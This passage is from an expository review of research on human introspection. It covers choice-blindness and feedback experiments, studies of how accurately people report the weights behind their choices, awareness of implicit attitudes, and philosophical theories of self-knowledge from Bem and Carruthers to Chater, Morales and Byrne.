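People's reports agreed with the computer's estimate on 71% of trials after true feedback and 57% after false feedback. Agreement in a control session without feedback was in between. Reports also agreed with the estimate more often when the brain signals had pointed clearly to one image. Rebouillat and colleagues conclude that people combine evidence from their own minds with cues from outside, and rely more on the outside cues when the inner evidence is weak.

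The researchers also found that after false feedback, people were less accurate when they were confident (46%) than when they were not (66%). After true feedback, people were more accurate when they were confident. The researchers take this to mean that weak inner evidence leaves people open to confident mistakes about their own choices.

That second finding calls for caution, because the computer was right only about 78% of the time in a training session where the researchers told people which image to attend to. If a woman concentrated on the face and the computer wrongly decided on the spiral, its "false" feedback would be the face. She would confidently say that this was the image she remembered choosing, and the results would count her as mistaken. Some of the confident errors probably arose this way. Rebouillat and colleagues checked that the strength of the brain signal did not differ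 between the computer's right and wrong guesses during training, which helps but does not remove the problem.

The evidence for an effect of feedback is stronger. The computer's mistakes would lower agreement equally after true and false feedback, so they cannot explain the difference between 71% and 57%. People's beliefs about where they had directed their attention seconds earlier depended partly on the feedback they saw on a screen.

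### Which conclusions about introspection survive

Each of the four explanations is probably right for some people in some experiments. People often noticed swaps without saying so when the photographs were distinctive and shown on a computer, but they still miss some swaps between unfamiliar faces even when they are trying to catch them. We don't know how common each was in the original card trick. The 13% of swaps that people reported on the spot is therefore a poor estimate of how many they noticed, and the other 87% is an even worse estimate of how often people don't know their own preferences.

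The Lund group's best reply is that people who accept a swap often later prefer what they were given, which would be odd if they had known it was not what they had chosen. Grassi and colleagues answer that these people may have changed their minds knowingly and then forgotten some of the details.

Grassi's first experiment weakens the claim that people confabulate in these experiments. Eight of the ten participants who noticed the swaps but stayed silent said they had given reasons for the swapped picture, so their explanations were not sincere mistakes about their own minds. A participant who mentions earrings that only the swapped face wore is still confabulating if she believes her explanation, but the remark alone doesn't show whether she does.

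Under all four explanations, a fluent account of a choice is weak evidence that the speaker knows why she made it. People can readily give reasons for a choice they did not make, and these sound much like reasons for real choices. Rebouillat's results also count against the claim that introspection is always direct, at least for brief and uncertain choices.

Higher detection rates would not show that people can see the causes of their choices. Vogel points out that a person could detect a swap without any access to her preferences, by noticing that the face was not the one she chose. A man who catches every swap knows which woman he pointed to, but he may still be wrong in thinking he chose her for her earrings.

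## How accurately people report their own choices and attitudes

The choice-blindness experiments could prove an explanation wrong, as when a man said he had chosen a woman for earrings she was not wearing. But they could not confirm correct explanations, or show how often people give them, because the researchers had no independent measure of what drove each person's choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, got one by having each person make a hundred similar choices.

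### Working out the reasons from the choices

In three studies, Americans recruited online chose between two options at a time, each described in a table by nine attributes. Two of the studies used imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The other used real films, with ratings of attributes such as plot and dialogue, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had picked. The researchers told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not tell them they would have to describe it afterwards.

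The researchers then estimated how much weight each person had given to each attribute. The method is easier to follow with two attributes. Suppose a woman chooses between homes that differ only in size and quietness, each scored from 0 to 1. On the simplest account, she multiplies each score by the weight she gives that attribute, adds the results, and tends to pick the home with the higher total. Here are three invented choices:

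| Choice | Home A | Home B | Her pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Size 0.8, quiet 0.3 | Size 0.5, quiet 0.9 | A |
| 2 | Size 0.9, quiet 0.2 | Size 0.4, quiet 0.6 | A |
| 3 | Size 0.6, quiet 0.1 | Size 0.5, quiet 0.9 | B |

If her weights are 0.9 for size and 0.3 for quiet, home A in the first choice is worth 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.81, and home B is worth 0.72. A standard formula gives the chance that she picks A as 1/(1 + e^(−5 × gap)), where the gap is A's value minus B's. Here the gap is 0.09, so the chance is 61%. The 5 describes how reliably she picks the better home, and researchers estimate it too. If the weights were swapped, A would be worth 0.51 and B 0.96, so she would pick A only about 10% of the time.

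Doing the same for all three choices shows how well different weights explain what she did:

| Weights | Chance of her pick in choice 1 | Choice 2 | Choice 3 | Chance of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size 0.9, quiet 0.3 | 61% | 84% | 68% | 35% |
| Size 0.3, quiet 0.9 | 10% | 26% | 97% | 2% |
| Size 1, quiet 0 | 82% | 92% | 38% | 29% |

Her three choices make it very unlikely that she mainly wants quiet, but they barely distinguish a woman who cares a little about quiet from one who looks only at size. That is why the researchers collected a hundred choices. A computer can then compare every possible set of weights instead of only three sets.

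The woman who looks only at size is using a shortcut. Morris and colleagues considered three: choosing by a single attribute, counting every attribute that matters equally, and noting which option is better on each attribute while ignoring by how much. Some of these can be combined, so there were six possible methods, including the full calculation. When the researchers tested their analysis on simulated decision-makers whose methods they knew, it identified the shortcuts correctly for more than 80% of them.

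Only 40% of the real participants used the full calculation. Researchers who studied such choices earlier had assumed that everybody did, so they may have marked some accurate reports as wrong.

### How accurate the reports were

After the last choice, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read a description of each shortcut and said how well it fitted what they had done. For each person, the researchers correlated the nine reported weights with the nine estimated ones:

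| Study | Average correlation | Average without people who used one attribute | Named the whole method correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same choices for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 35% |
| Homes, different choices for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | 36% |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 47% |

Random guessing would name the whole method correctly about 17% of the time, so people did two to three times better than chance. About half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations fell only slightly when these people were excluded. People might also have scored well just by knowing which attributes they had ignored. When the researchers counted only each person's three most important attributes, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films.

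The lower figures for films may be the better guide to ordinary life, because the options were real and only 15% of people relied on one attribute. Even with films, people knew a good deal about what had influenced them.

Some people were almost perfectly accurate and others did worse than chance. Participants' performance on tests of reasoning and attention did not reliably predict their accuracy, and neither did how much insight they thought they had into themselves. People's confidence in their self-knowledge therefore seems to be a poor guide to how well they know their own minds.

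The researchers also described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average they expected a correlation of 0.44. Only three guessed 0.80, and nobody guessed higher. Senior faculty were the furthest off, with an average guess of 0.32. But the experts predicted that 36% of people would name the whole method, which was almost exactly right.

### Access or good inference

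To test whether people had inferred their weights from their own choices, Morris and colleagues paired new participants with the original ones. Each observer watched all hundred of one person's choices, then answered the same questions about that person. Observers, unlike the people they watched, earned more money for more accurate answers. This was a harder comparison than Nisbett and Bellows had used, because their outsiders had only a general description.

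The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the people who had made the choices. Observers therefore achieved much of the same accuracy about homes just by watching. But the people who had made the choices did better in both studies, and were 24% to 35% more likely than observers to name the whole method correctly.

The participants must have known something that observers did not, but they need not have learned it by watching themselves choose. A woman who has always hated traffic noise could report that traffic weighed heavily in her choices without having noticed anything during the experiment. Nisbett and Wilson would have called this knowledge of a private fact about herself, not access to a mental process.

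Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. People with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate, and observers were no more accurate about people of similar age and background. This evidence is limited, because a person can know that she hates noise without having rented many homes, and two women of the same age from the same town may disagree completely about noise.

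The results for shortcuts are more useful here, since few people have a prior theory about whether they consider how much bigger a home is or only that it is bigger. People still described their own shortcuts more accurately than observers did, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation, compared with roughly half for the weights. Knowledge of their own tastes may therefore explain a good part of their advantage on the weights. But shortcuts are harder to estimate, which could have hidden some of their advantage there.

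Even if the woman did rely on knowing her tastes, she did not confabulate. She knew that she wanted a quiet street, that wish guided her choices, and she said so. This fits Wilson's later view that people can know the causes of their behaviour when those causes are conscious thoughts.

### Processes that people could notice but don't

Some people may report the same kind of choice less accurately than others because they weren't paying attention to how they were choosing. Morris (2025) develops this idea into a general hypothesis in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*. In a famous experiment on inattentional blindness, people busy with a task failed to see somebody in a gorilla suit walk through the scene they were watching, although anybody told to look for the gorilla sees it easily. Morris proposes that people also miss events in their own minds because their attention is elsewhere, which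 he calls internal inattentional blindness.

The hypothesis conflicts with Wilson and Dunn's view that most unconscious processes cannot be introspected because of how the mind is built. Morris accepts that this is true of some processes, such as the early stages of vision. He is interested in processes like the one people use to judge how common homicide is. A person tries to think of examples, finds that they come to mind easily, and concludes that homicide must be common. She probably cannot observe how her memory finds the examples, but Morris thinks that with the right kind of attention she could notice that she was judging by how easily they came to mind.

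The evidence for this is mostly indirect, as he admits. Therapists have long assumed something like it. Aaron Beck, a founder of cognitive therapy, wrote that his patients were "only dimly aware" of certain thoughts until he directed their attention to them. But patients also learn their therapist's theories, and may report what those theories predict. Schooler's study, in which readers had not noticed their minds wandering until someone asked, is better evidence, though a stray thought is a state and not a process. In another experiment, people received feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy in a visual task. They became better at judging their own accuracy, and the improvement carried over to a memory task. They might have gained access to more of their own thinking, or they might have learned better ways to guess how they were doing.

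People told about the gorilla can see it at once, but according to Morris, attending to one's own thinking takes practice. The mental steps may last only tenths of a second, they are much fainter than anything on a screen, and the person has to watch them while doing the task. People who try tend to start justifying what they did, and they may not like what they find. These obstacles are plausible, but they make the hypothesis hard to refute, because a supporter can blame any failure on too little training. A fair test would have to fix the amount of training in advance.

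Morris describes a possible test of whether training helps people report what influences their attitudes. People like things more after seeing them repeatedly, but they usually deny that familiarity affected them and mention some other quality instead. Researchers could train some people to attend to their thoughts and feelings, then see whether they were more likely than untrained people to report the influence of familiarity.

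They would also have to show that the training had improved people's access and not just their guesses. Morris suggests several ways to do this:

- The training could have nothing to do with the process. A meditation course teaches people to notice their thoughts, but it doesn't tell them that familiarity makes things more likeable.
- Researchers could ask about something that is hard to guess. Repetition has no effect on liking if all the showings of an item come one after another. People who had merely learned the theory would say that familiarity had influenced them in this case too, while people with access should say that it had not.
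- Observers could take the same training. If it improved people's reports about themselves more than their guesses about others, better theories of how minds work would not explain the difference.

He accepts that even these tests could not completely rule out better inference. Trained people might become more skilled at reading private clues, such as a faint sense of ease, without observing the process. Or they might notice no more than before but remember more of it. Psychologists still disagree about whether people fail to see the gorilla or see it and forget it at once. The same doubt applies to thoughts, as it did to Armstrong's truck driver.

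### Predicting one's own implicit attitudes

Morris thought that, of the experimental work, research on implicit attitudes came closest to supporting his hypothesis. Implicit attitudes are quick, automatic reactions that may differ from a person's stated opinions. The usual measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which times people as they sort words and pictures. In one round, a person presses one key for men and words about mathematics, and another for women and words about language. In another round, the pairings switch. If she is faster in the first round, her score indicates that she associates men with mathematics.

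Many psychologists assumed that people could not know these associations. In 2014, Adam Hahn and his colleagues tested this by showing people pictures of five pairs of social groups, such as Black and White people, and asking them to predict their scores before they took the tests. The participants could predict which of their scores would be higher and which lower. *Awareness and Calibration* reports a similar result for tests about baked goods, with a median correlation of 0.59 between each person's predictions and scores.

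The finding held in all 17 exact repetitions combined in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024), with people predicting the pattern of their scores each time. Hahn ran or closely supervised all of them. The average correlation was 0.56 after correction, with 0.61 in laboratories and 0.37 online. *Further Evidence That People Are Aware of Their Implicit Attitudes* (Andreychik, Conlon and colleagues, 2023) reports that people can also predict their results on two other implicit measures.

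But accurate predictions may come from knowing one's culture. Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, had 86 people, nearly all of them students, predict their scores on five tests of gender stereotypes. The average correlation was 0.63. When they replaced each person's predictions with those of a randomly chosen participant, it was still 0.56, so anyone who knows the common stereotypes can predict a stranger's results nearly as well as her own. People's own predictions did better in all 1,000 random pairings, so they seem to have known something about themselves as well, but this self-knowledge added fairly little.

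Researchers have since tried to remove this shared knowledge by creating new attitudes in the laboratory. In *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2024) pushed 4,448 people's implicit and stated attitudes in opposite directions, so that anyone who predicted their implicit attitudes from their stated ones would be wrong. People's predictions were either unrelated to their implicit attitudes or accurate only when the two kinds agreed.

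*Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined* reports eight experiments of this kind, with 6,794 people. On average, their predictions went in the direction of their stated attitudes, not their implicit ones. The association between predictions and implicit attitudes was 0.35 among people whose stated and implicit attitudes pointed the same way, but only 0.06 among those whose attitudes pointed in opposite directions.

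This is strong evidence that people inferred these attitudes, and it weakens what Morris, a co-author of the 2024 paper, had called the closest support for his own hypothesis. But reactions acquired minutes earlier may be harder to feel than ones people have had since childhood, and the experiments had changed implicit attitudes much less than stated ones (0.22 against 0.59). People might have access to their strong reactions but have to guess about weak ones.

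*A Patchier Picture Still* objects to the philosopher Jules Holroyd's argument that people learn about their implicit attitudes only by observing their own behaviour, because Hahn's participants predicted their scores before taking the tests. The participants could not yet have observed how they behaved on the tests, but they could remember how they had behaved in the past and notice how they reacted to the pictures in front of them.

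Predicting their results on tests of implicit bias may draw people's attention to reactions they usually ignore. In six studies, Hahn and Gawronski's *Facing one's implicit biases* found that making these predictions brought people's stated preferences closer to their test results or made them more willing to admit to racial bias. Taking the tests without predicting the results did not reliably do this. Hahn and Goedderz, in *Trait-unconsciousness, State-unconsciousness, Preconsciousness, and Social Miscalibration in the Context of Implicit Evaluations*, conclude that people can become aware of their implicit attitudes, though they may be unaware of them at a particular time.

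People's scores often surprise them, even though they seem able to predict them. Goedderz (2023) found that the same people who predicted the pattern correctly also underestimated their scores and gave them the wrong labels. This makes sense if people know which of their reactions are stronger but not how strong they are compared with other people's. Someone may know that he likes leek soup more than tomato soup without knowing whether he likes soup more than most people do. In the study of gender stereotypes, the correlation was only 0.24 when the researchers compared different people on the same test.

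### Why people do better in some studies than in others

People were much more accurate about homes and films than the stocking study would suggest, but the two kinds of study asked about very different things. Gawronski and Corneille (2024) argue in *Unawareness of attitudes, their environmental causes, and their behavioral effects* that there is surprisingly little strong evidence for any of these three kinds of unawareness.

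The people choosing homes reported a policy they had applied a hundred times, so someone who went by location had many chances to notice this and correct a wrong impression. The position of the stockings affected the shoppers in only one choice. People might also describe their general policy accurately and still be wrong about a single choice. Someone who correctly says that she cares most about location may have picked one home for its kitchen, or by pressing the wrong button.

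The homes also came with a plainly worded list of everything that could have mattered, and each item was a sensible reason to choose a home. In contrast, position on a table is not a sensible reason to buy stockings, and nobody listed it among their qualities. Kozuch and Nichols's respondents had expected people to notice the influence of a webcam but not of a drawing of an eye, and this expectation may have been roughly correct. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of influences that are not listed in a table.

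Smith and Miller objected that averaging across people can hide accurate reports. Morris and colleagues largely answered this objection by comparing each person's report with that person's own choices.

How soon people are asked only partly explains how accurate their reports are. The students who had learned "ocean-moon" answered right after naming a detergent and still missed the influence of the words, while the people choosing homes answered after at least twelve minutes of choices and were mostly right. Asking promptly helps people report a thought that would otherwise fade. It helps less with a rule they have been using all along, and it does not help them report an influence they never noticed.

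Morris and colleagues suggest an experiment that would combine the two kinds of study. Partway through the hundred choices, researchers would add subtle visual cues, which can change how people weigh attributes in ways that would be hard to guess. People relying on knowledge of their own tastes should keep reporting their old weights, while people with access to the process should be able to report the change.

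## Theories of introspection

Nora is waiting in a restaurant for her brother, who is forty minutes late. She has sighed twice, checked her phone several times and said "not again" to herself. When a friend asks what is wrong, she says, "I am annoyed with him." Most people who study introspection would agree that she is probably right, but they disagree about how she knows.

According to inference accounts, she concludes that she is annoyed from evidence such as the sighs, the silent words and her brother's record. According to detection accounts, some mechanism in her mind registers the annoyance without interpreting any evidence. Other philosophers think that people giving a report like hers often make up their minds as they answer, as she may be doing about her brother. The people who accurately reported how they chose homes could have known this in any of these ways.

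### Inferring one's own state of mind

In the 1960s the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people learn their own attitudes partly by observing what they do and in what circumstances. For instance, someone who sometimes drives across town for Thai food might conclude from this that she likes it.

Bem tested the idea on an experiment in which Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that some dull tasks were enjoyable. Those who got $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who got $20. Festinger thought that people found it stressful to have misled somebody for so little, and relieved the stress by deciding that the tasks had not been so bad. Bem thought they had inferred their attitudes from their own behaviour. Someone who praises a task for $20 is probably doing it for the money, but someone who praises it for $1 may well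 mean it. He described the experiment to outsiders, and their guesses about the participants' attitudes followed the same pattern. Critics replied that the participants, unlike the outsiders, knew how bored they had been. When other researchers told outsiders more about the participants' original attitudes, their guesses matched the participants' ratings less closely.

On this theory, Nora notices the sighs and the phone, sees that nobody is making her sigh, and concludes that she is annoyed. A stranger at the next table could do the same. Bem accepted that people also have inner cues, and thought they rely on their behaviour mainly when those cues are weak or ambiguous. The theory has most trouble explaining how Nora could know she is annoyed while sitting still with a pleasant expression.

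Gopnik thinks that children gradually build a theory of how minds work and apply it to everybody, including themselves. Some of her best evidence comes from an experiment in which three-year-olds saw a sweet box, expected sweets, and found pencils inside. When asked what they had thought was in the box before it was opened, many said pencils. They also said that another child who had not looked inside would think it held pencils. Older children usually got both questions right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gopnik finds the same parallel between self and others for wanting and pretending.

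Simple forgetting does not explain these mistakes very well. The experimenters also showed the children a toy house with an apple inside, then replaced the apple with a doll, and most of the children could say that the apple had been there first. They could remember an earlier state of the world, but not their own earlier beliefs. In 2001 Henry Wellman and colleagues combined the results of many experiments on false beliefs and found that young children judged their own false beliefs about as badly as other people's.

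A detection theorist can still explain the results. A three-year-old who does not yet understand that a belief can be false cannot say "I thought there were sweets", however well she can detect her present beliefs. The question is also about a belief she has just given up. So the experiments make it likely that children need a theory of mind to describe their own beliefs, but they do not show that children use the theory to find out what they believe.

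On Gopnik's account, Nora has some private evidence, perhaps a tightness in her chest, and a theory that people get annoyed with those who let them down. She puts the two together so quickly that the answer seems obvious. Gopnik says little about how Nora notices the tightness, allowing only that people may detect some of their mental activity "in a vague and unspecified way".

In his 2002 book, Wilson called the mental processes that go on outside awareness the "adaptive unconscious". He disagreed with Freud about what these processes do and why people cannot introspect them. Wilson thought people use them for ordinary perception, learning and judgment, whereas Freud saw the unconscious as a store of primitive urges. Wilson and Dunn accept that people try to push painful thoughts away, but they found no study that met all five of their criteria for repression.

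Wilson and Dunn point out that joggers say a hill is steeper after a long run, but are just as accurate when they tilt a board by hand to match the slope. So a person can have two assessments of the same hill, and report one while acting on the other. If annoyance is similar, Nora might tell her friend that she is not bothered and then be short with her brother all evening. The theory explains how she could be wrong about her feelings. But Wilson also thinks that people have access to many of their feelings, and the theory explains much less about how she could be right.

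Peter Carruthers developed the most detailed inference account, the interpretive sensory-access theory, in a 2009 article and a 2011 book. It holds that people use a single faculty to read their own minds and other people's, and that this faculty evolved for understanding others. The faculty receives whatever a person sees, hears, imagines, says to herself or feels in her body, and it can draw on her memories and knowledge of the situation. It has no direct access to her beliefs, decisions or wishes, and has to infer them from this other information.

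In Nora's case, the faculty receives the words "not again", the tightness in her chest and the sight of an empty chair. It interprets the silent words much as it would interpret the same words from her friend, and concludes that she is annoyed. Carruthers accepts that she is directly aware of the words and the tightness, but holds that she has to infer that she blames her brother. She might get this wrong if the cues were ambiguous, for example if "not again" came from the fear that he had crashed his car a second time.

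Unlike Bem's version, this theory predicts that people will usually know themselves better than strangers do, because they have far more evidence. It therefore fits the finding that people described how they chose homes more accurately than observers who had watched every choice.

### Chater's claim that there is nothing to find

According to all these theories, Nora is either annoyed or not before anyone asks her. Chater denies this. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), he argued that people have no hidden beliefs, motives or fears beneath the surface of their thoughts, and he restated the argument in 2026. *Out with folk psychology, in with what* (Blackmore and Troscianko, 2021) quotes his summary: "Common-sense psychology isn't true". *Nick Chater's The Mind is Flat* (Collins, 2019) quotes a passage in which Chater puts inner beliefs and desires in the same category as evil spirits and guardian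 angels.

On Chater's account, Nora's brain takes the friend's question, together with whatever she is thinking and feeling at the time, and improvises the answer "I am annoyed with him" to make sense of them. The answer can go wrong only by being inconsistent with what she says or does next, because there was no earlier state for it to match. Chater compares real people with characters in novels. There are no facts about Anna Karenina beyond what Tolstoy wrote, and Chater thinks our sense of depth in one another is the same kind of illusion.

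Chater supports this partly with evidence that vision also gives people a false sense of completeness. One of his examples, described in a review excerpted in Book Marks' *The Mind Is Flat*, is eye-tracking software that can fill a page with Xs and put a real word only where the reader is looking. The reader has the impression of a full page of text. On Chater's view, beliefs similarly seem to be waiting in the mind because an answer turns up whenever we look for one.

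The comparison is weaker than it seems. The software fooled readers because ordinary pages are full of words before anyone looks at them. Readers take in only a word or so at a time on either kind of page, so this limit cannot show which kind they are reading. Similarly, Nora may put her annoyance into words only when her friend asks, whether or not she was already annoyed.

Choice blindness and the split-brain cases, which Chater also uses, leave a similar gap. They show that people can make up a reason when they do not know the real one, but not that there is no real one. The split-brain patient who explained his choice of a shovel by referring to a chicken shed was wrong about why he had picked it, but there was a reason, the snow scene he had been shown. Participants in the choice-blindness studies who later picked the same face again presumably had something lasting in them that made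 them prefer it.

Reviewers of *The Mind Is Flat* (2018) have mostly objected to its claim that people have no desires, motives or fears. In Times Higher Education, the Cambridge psychologist Tristan Bekinschtein welcomed the idea that people improvise their choices, but he believes that his memories form his desires.

Chater thinks people are fairly consistent because they follow precedent, with each improvised thought drawing on earlier ones. Someone who has complained about traffic noise for years will go on doing so without consulting a stored desire for quiet. That is a reasonable theory of how a preference works, but it makes his claim that people have no preferences less dramatic. If a woman's memories reliably lead her to choose the quieter home, most people would say that she wants a quiet home. According to the introduction to his 2026 article, Chater's argument also makes consumer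 surveys useless. That claim is hard to reconcile with how accurately people reported what had mattered to them in choosing homes.

Chater's case is stronger for questions that a person has never considered. If someone asks Nora whether she is more annoyed by her brother's lateness or by his failure to ring, there may well be no answer until she gives one.

### Registering a state without interpreting it

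The philosopher David Armstrong described introspection as a "self-scanning process in the brain". Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich worked out a simple version of this idea in 2003. They picture the mind as having a "belief box" and a "desire box", by which they mean only that beliefs and desires play different roles. A Monitoring Mechanism copies what is in a box, adds "I believe that" or "I desire that" to the front, and puts the result in the belief box. If a man wants his father to fly to Hong Kong on Sunday, the mechanism gives him the belief that he wants this.

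This explains some of what Nora knows. If her desire box contains "my brother arrives soon", she will come to believe that she wants him to arrive soon. Annoyance is harder to explain, because it is partly a feeling and has no obvious box. Nichols and Stich propose another mechanism for perceptions, which might account for the feeling, but they leave its details open. They also agree with Gopnik that people often apply a theory of mind to themselves, so much of what Nora says might come from inference even if their account is right.

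The philosopher Alvin Goldman objected that Nichols and Stich do not explain how the mechanism can tell a belief from a desire. What makes something a desire is largely what it would lead a person to do, and a copying device cannot detect that. Their account also does not explain how people know that they want one thing more than another. Goldman suggests that a person attends to a mental state and sorts it into a broad category, much as she might recognise something as a bird. She can also tell roughly how strong it is. She cannot have a ready-made category for every possible content, so she copies the content into her belief about the state.

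On this account, Nora recognises her state as moderate annoyance and copies over the part about her brother. She could misclassify the state, for example if she is mainly hungry. It is harder to see how she could mistake one state for another with Nichols and Stich's mechanism, unless the mechanism breaks down altogether.

Morales, in *Introspection Is Signal Detection*, gives a more exact account of when to expect such mistakes, based on signal detection theory, which engineers developed to evaluate radar and psychologists later applied to perception. His paper deals with sensory experiences, chiefly pain, but he thinks the model could cover emotions and anything else that varies in intensity.

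When Nora attends to how she feels, the feeling produces an inner signal, *i*. A stronger feeling usually produces a stronger signal, but there is always some random variation, and she gets some signal even when she is not annoyed. The signals she gets when annoyed and the signals she gets when calm therefore form two overlapping distributions. She has only the signal to go on, so she says that she is annoyed if *i* is above a threshold, called the criterion. If the two distributions have the same spread, her sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between their averages in standard deviations:

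*d′* = (average signal when annoyed − average signal when calm) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose that her signals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 when she is calm, 1 when she is mildly annoyed and 3 when she is furious. Her sensitivity is then 1 for mild annoyance and 3 for fury. These are the chances that she will say she is annoyed:

| Criterion | When calm | When mildly annoyed | When furious |
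|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 16% | 50% | 98% |
| 2 | 2% | 16% | 84% |

Her criterion can change from day to day while her sensitivity stays the same. If she knows that her brother's lateness always annoys her, she may need only a weak signal to conclude that she is annoyed. She will then miss fewer episodes of mild annoyance, but more often claim to be annoyed when she is calm. Further thresholds on either side of the criterion determine how sure she is. With a criterion of 1, she might respond to a signal of 1.2 by saying "I suppose I'm a bit annoyed".

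Morales uses the model to explain why some dental patients yelp and report intense pain although an anaesthetic has made pain impossible. Fear and the vibration of the drill may have produced an unusually strong signal, or fear may have lowered the patient's criterion. He also answers the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, who thought it made no sense to imagine someone being in extreme pain and unaware of it. Morales thinks such cases should be very rare, but only because the pain is extreme. Someone whose painkillers have left only slight pain could easily think the pain had gone.

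The model explains why it is so hard to imagine being wrong about agony and so easy to be unsure about a slight mood. But it does less to explain the rest of Nora's report, because she might detect that she is annoyed from a signal that varies only in strength, but she cannot detect from it that she is annoyed with her brother and not with the waiter. Her sensitivity is also hard to measure. In perception research, sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms), where *z* turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations. With a criterion of 1, she detects mild annoyance 50% of the time and has 16% false alarms, so *d′* is 0 − (−1) = 1. To use this formula, a researcher has to know when she really was annoyed, but experimenters cannot switch annoyance on and off as they can a light.

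Morales relies instead on experiments in which people judge something they have seen and then say how confident they are. Patients with damage to the front of the brain saw the stimuli normally, but their confidence was about half as efficient at distinguishing their correct answers from their mistakes. So people can lose some insight into their perceptions while still perceiving normally, as a detection account would predict. Carruthers could accept this, because he agrees that people have direct access to sensory experience. He disagrees with Nichols, Stich and Goldman about beliefs, wishes and decisions.

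### Making up one's mind

The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that if somebody asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about the same things as you would if asked whether there will be one, rather than looking into your mind. Philosophers call this view transparency, since you seem to look straight through your own mind at the world. Alex Byrne turns it into a rule that if something is the case, you should believe that you believe it, just as you should believe that somebody is at the door if the doorbell rings.

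Byrne proposes that people learn what they believe by following the rule "If p, believe that you believe that p." This rule is safer than "If the doorbell rings, believe that someone is at the door," which fails when children ring and run away. A person who applies Byrne's rule after concluding that there will be a third world war does believe that there will be one, even if she is wrong about the war. This explains how people can know their beliefs so easily without an inner eye.

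It is less clear that the rule works for annoyance. Nora could consider whether her brother has behaved badly, and say she is annoyed if he has. But concluding that he has behaved badly does not make her annoyed in the way that concluding there will be a war makes her believe it. She might think he was thoughtless and feel little about it. Or she might learn that his train broke down, decide she has no reason to be annoyed, and stay annoyed.

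Richard Moran, who limits his account mainly to beliefs, desires and intentions, emphasises that people who consider questions about their own attitudes are often making up their minds. Victoria McGeer argues that people also try to live up to what they say about themselves. She compares a person describing herself to a driver saying where the car is going. A passenger might predict the same destination, but the driver can steer the car there. Once Nora has told her friend that she is annoyed, she has a reason to be cool towards her brother when he arrives, and her vague irritation may become a definite grievance. Daniel Dennett similarly argues that ordering from a menu may commit a diner to a more specific wish than he had before the waiter came.

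The students who wrote about their reasons for liking jam may have been making up their minds in this way. Reports made like this give others weaker evidence of what a person thought or felt before. For example, if Nora's annoyance took shape as she spoke, her words are poor evidence of how she felt ten minutes earlier.

On a view associated with Ludwig Wittgenstein, saying "I am annoyed with him" may simply express the annoyance, as a scowl does. A child learns to say "it hurts" where she used to cry, and need not examine her pain first. People don't usually ask someone who scowls how she knows she is annoyed. But a speaker can also use the statement as a premise, for example to conclude that she should not ring him yet, and it is hard to do that with a scowl.

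These views are compatible with one another and with a detection mechanism. Schwitzgebel thinks that a person judging her own experience uses whatever means are available, just as a conference visitor needs no special faculty to take in a poster. He may be right, but his view predicts very little until he specifies which method people use when.

### Mistakes about attitudes

Carruthers, and Nichols and Stich, make clearer predictions, and they conflict on three points:

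| | Carruthers | Nichols and Stich |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes about one's own present attitudes | Whenever the cues are misleading | When the mechanism fails or people rely on theory instead |
| Knowledge of one's own mind and of other minds | Should break down together | Either can break down alone |
| Knowing a thought without any image, words, feeling or other clue | Does not happen | Perfectly ordinary |

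Detection theorists can accept almost everything that Nisbett and Wilson found, because the mechanism that Nichols and Stich describe is supposed to register mental states, not their causes. The shoppers were wrong about why they preferred a pair of stockings, but they did prefer it. Nora might be wrong that her brother's lateness caused her annoyance, when the real cause was missing lunch, and still be right that she is annoyed. Nisbett and Wilson themselves thought that people know many of their own states.

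Carruthers replied that people also make mistakes about their present attitudes. In one set of experiments, students who believed they were testing headphones nodded or shook their heads while they listened to a message. Those who nodded agreed with the message more than those who shook their heads when its arguments were good, and less when they were poor. They seem to have taken the nodding as a sign that they trusted their own thoughts about the message, favourable or unfavourable. Carruthers also mentioned a split-brain patient who began to walk because of a command flashed to his right hemisphere, and said that he was going to get a Coke. The patient was mistaken about his intention, not only about its cause.

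Carruthers also relies on experiments in which people write an essay against their own opinion. If they feel that they wrote it freely, they usually report an opinion closer to the essay afterwards. But if they can first say that the issue is trivial, or that they were not responsible, they tend to do that and still report their old opinion. Carruthers concludes that writing the essay did not change what they thought, and that they reported a different opinion because it was the first available way to feel better about themselves.

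His examples are good evidence that people use their behaviour to work out their attitudes, but weaker evidence that the reports were false. The students who nodded may have come to hold the opinions they reported, though for a bad reason. The essay writers may have changed their minds when they saw the questionnaire, as Moran would expect. The patient who spoke of a Coke is a better case of a false report, but his left hemisphere had no intention to detect when he stood up. Nichols and Stich could say that people fall back on inference when the mechanism has nothing to copy.

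Carruthers thinks this answer makes their theory too easy to defend. If people sometimes detect their attitudes and sometimes infer them, and cannot tell the difference, the theory can fit any experimental result unless it predicts when each will happen. He is right to ask for such a prediction. The experiments on newly created implicit attitudes, which people mostly guessed from the attitudes they had stated, somewhat support him, though Nichols and Stich might reply that a quick automatic reaction is not the sort of belief or desire their mechanism copies.

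### Autism and schizophrenia

If people use the same faculty to understand their own minds and other people's, damage to it should impair both abilities. Nichols and Stich argued that either can be impaired without the other. They pointed out that autistic people do poorly on many tests of understanding other minds, yet describe their own thoughts in detail in autobiographies. They also argued that people with schizophrenia reason well about other minds but may fail to recognise their own actions as theirs or struggle to report their thoughts.

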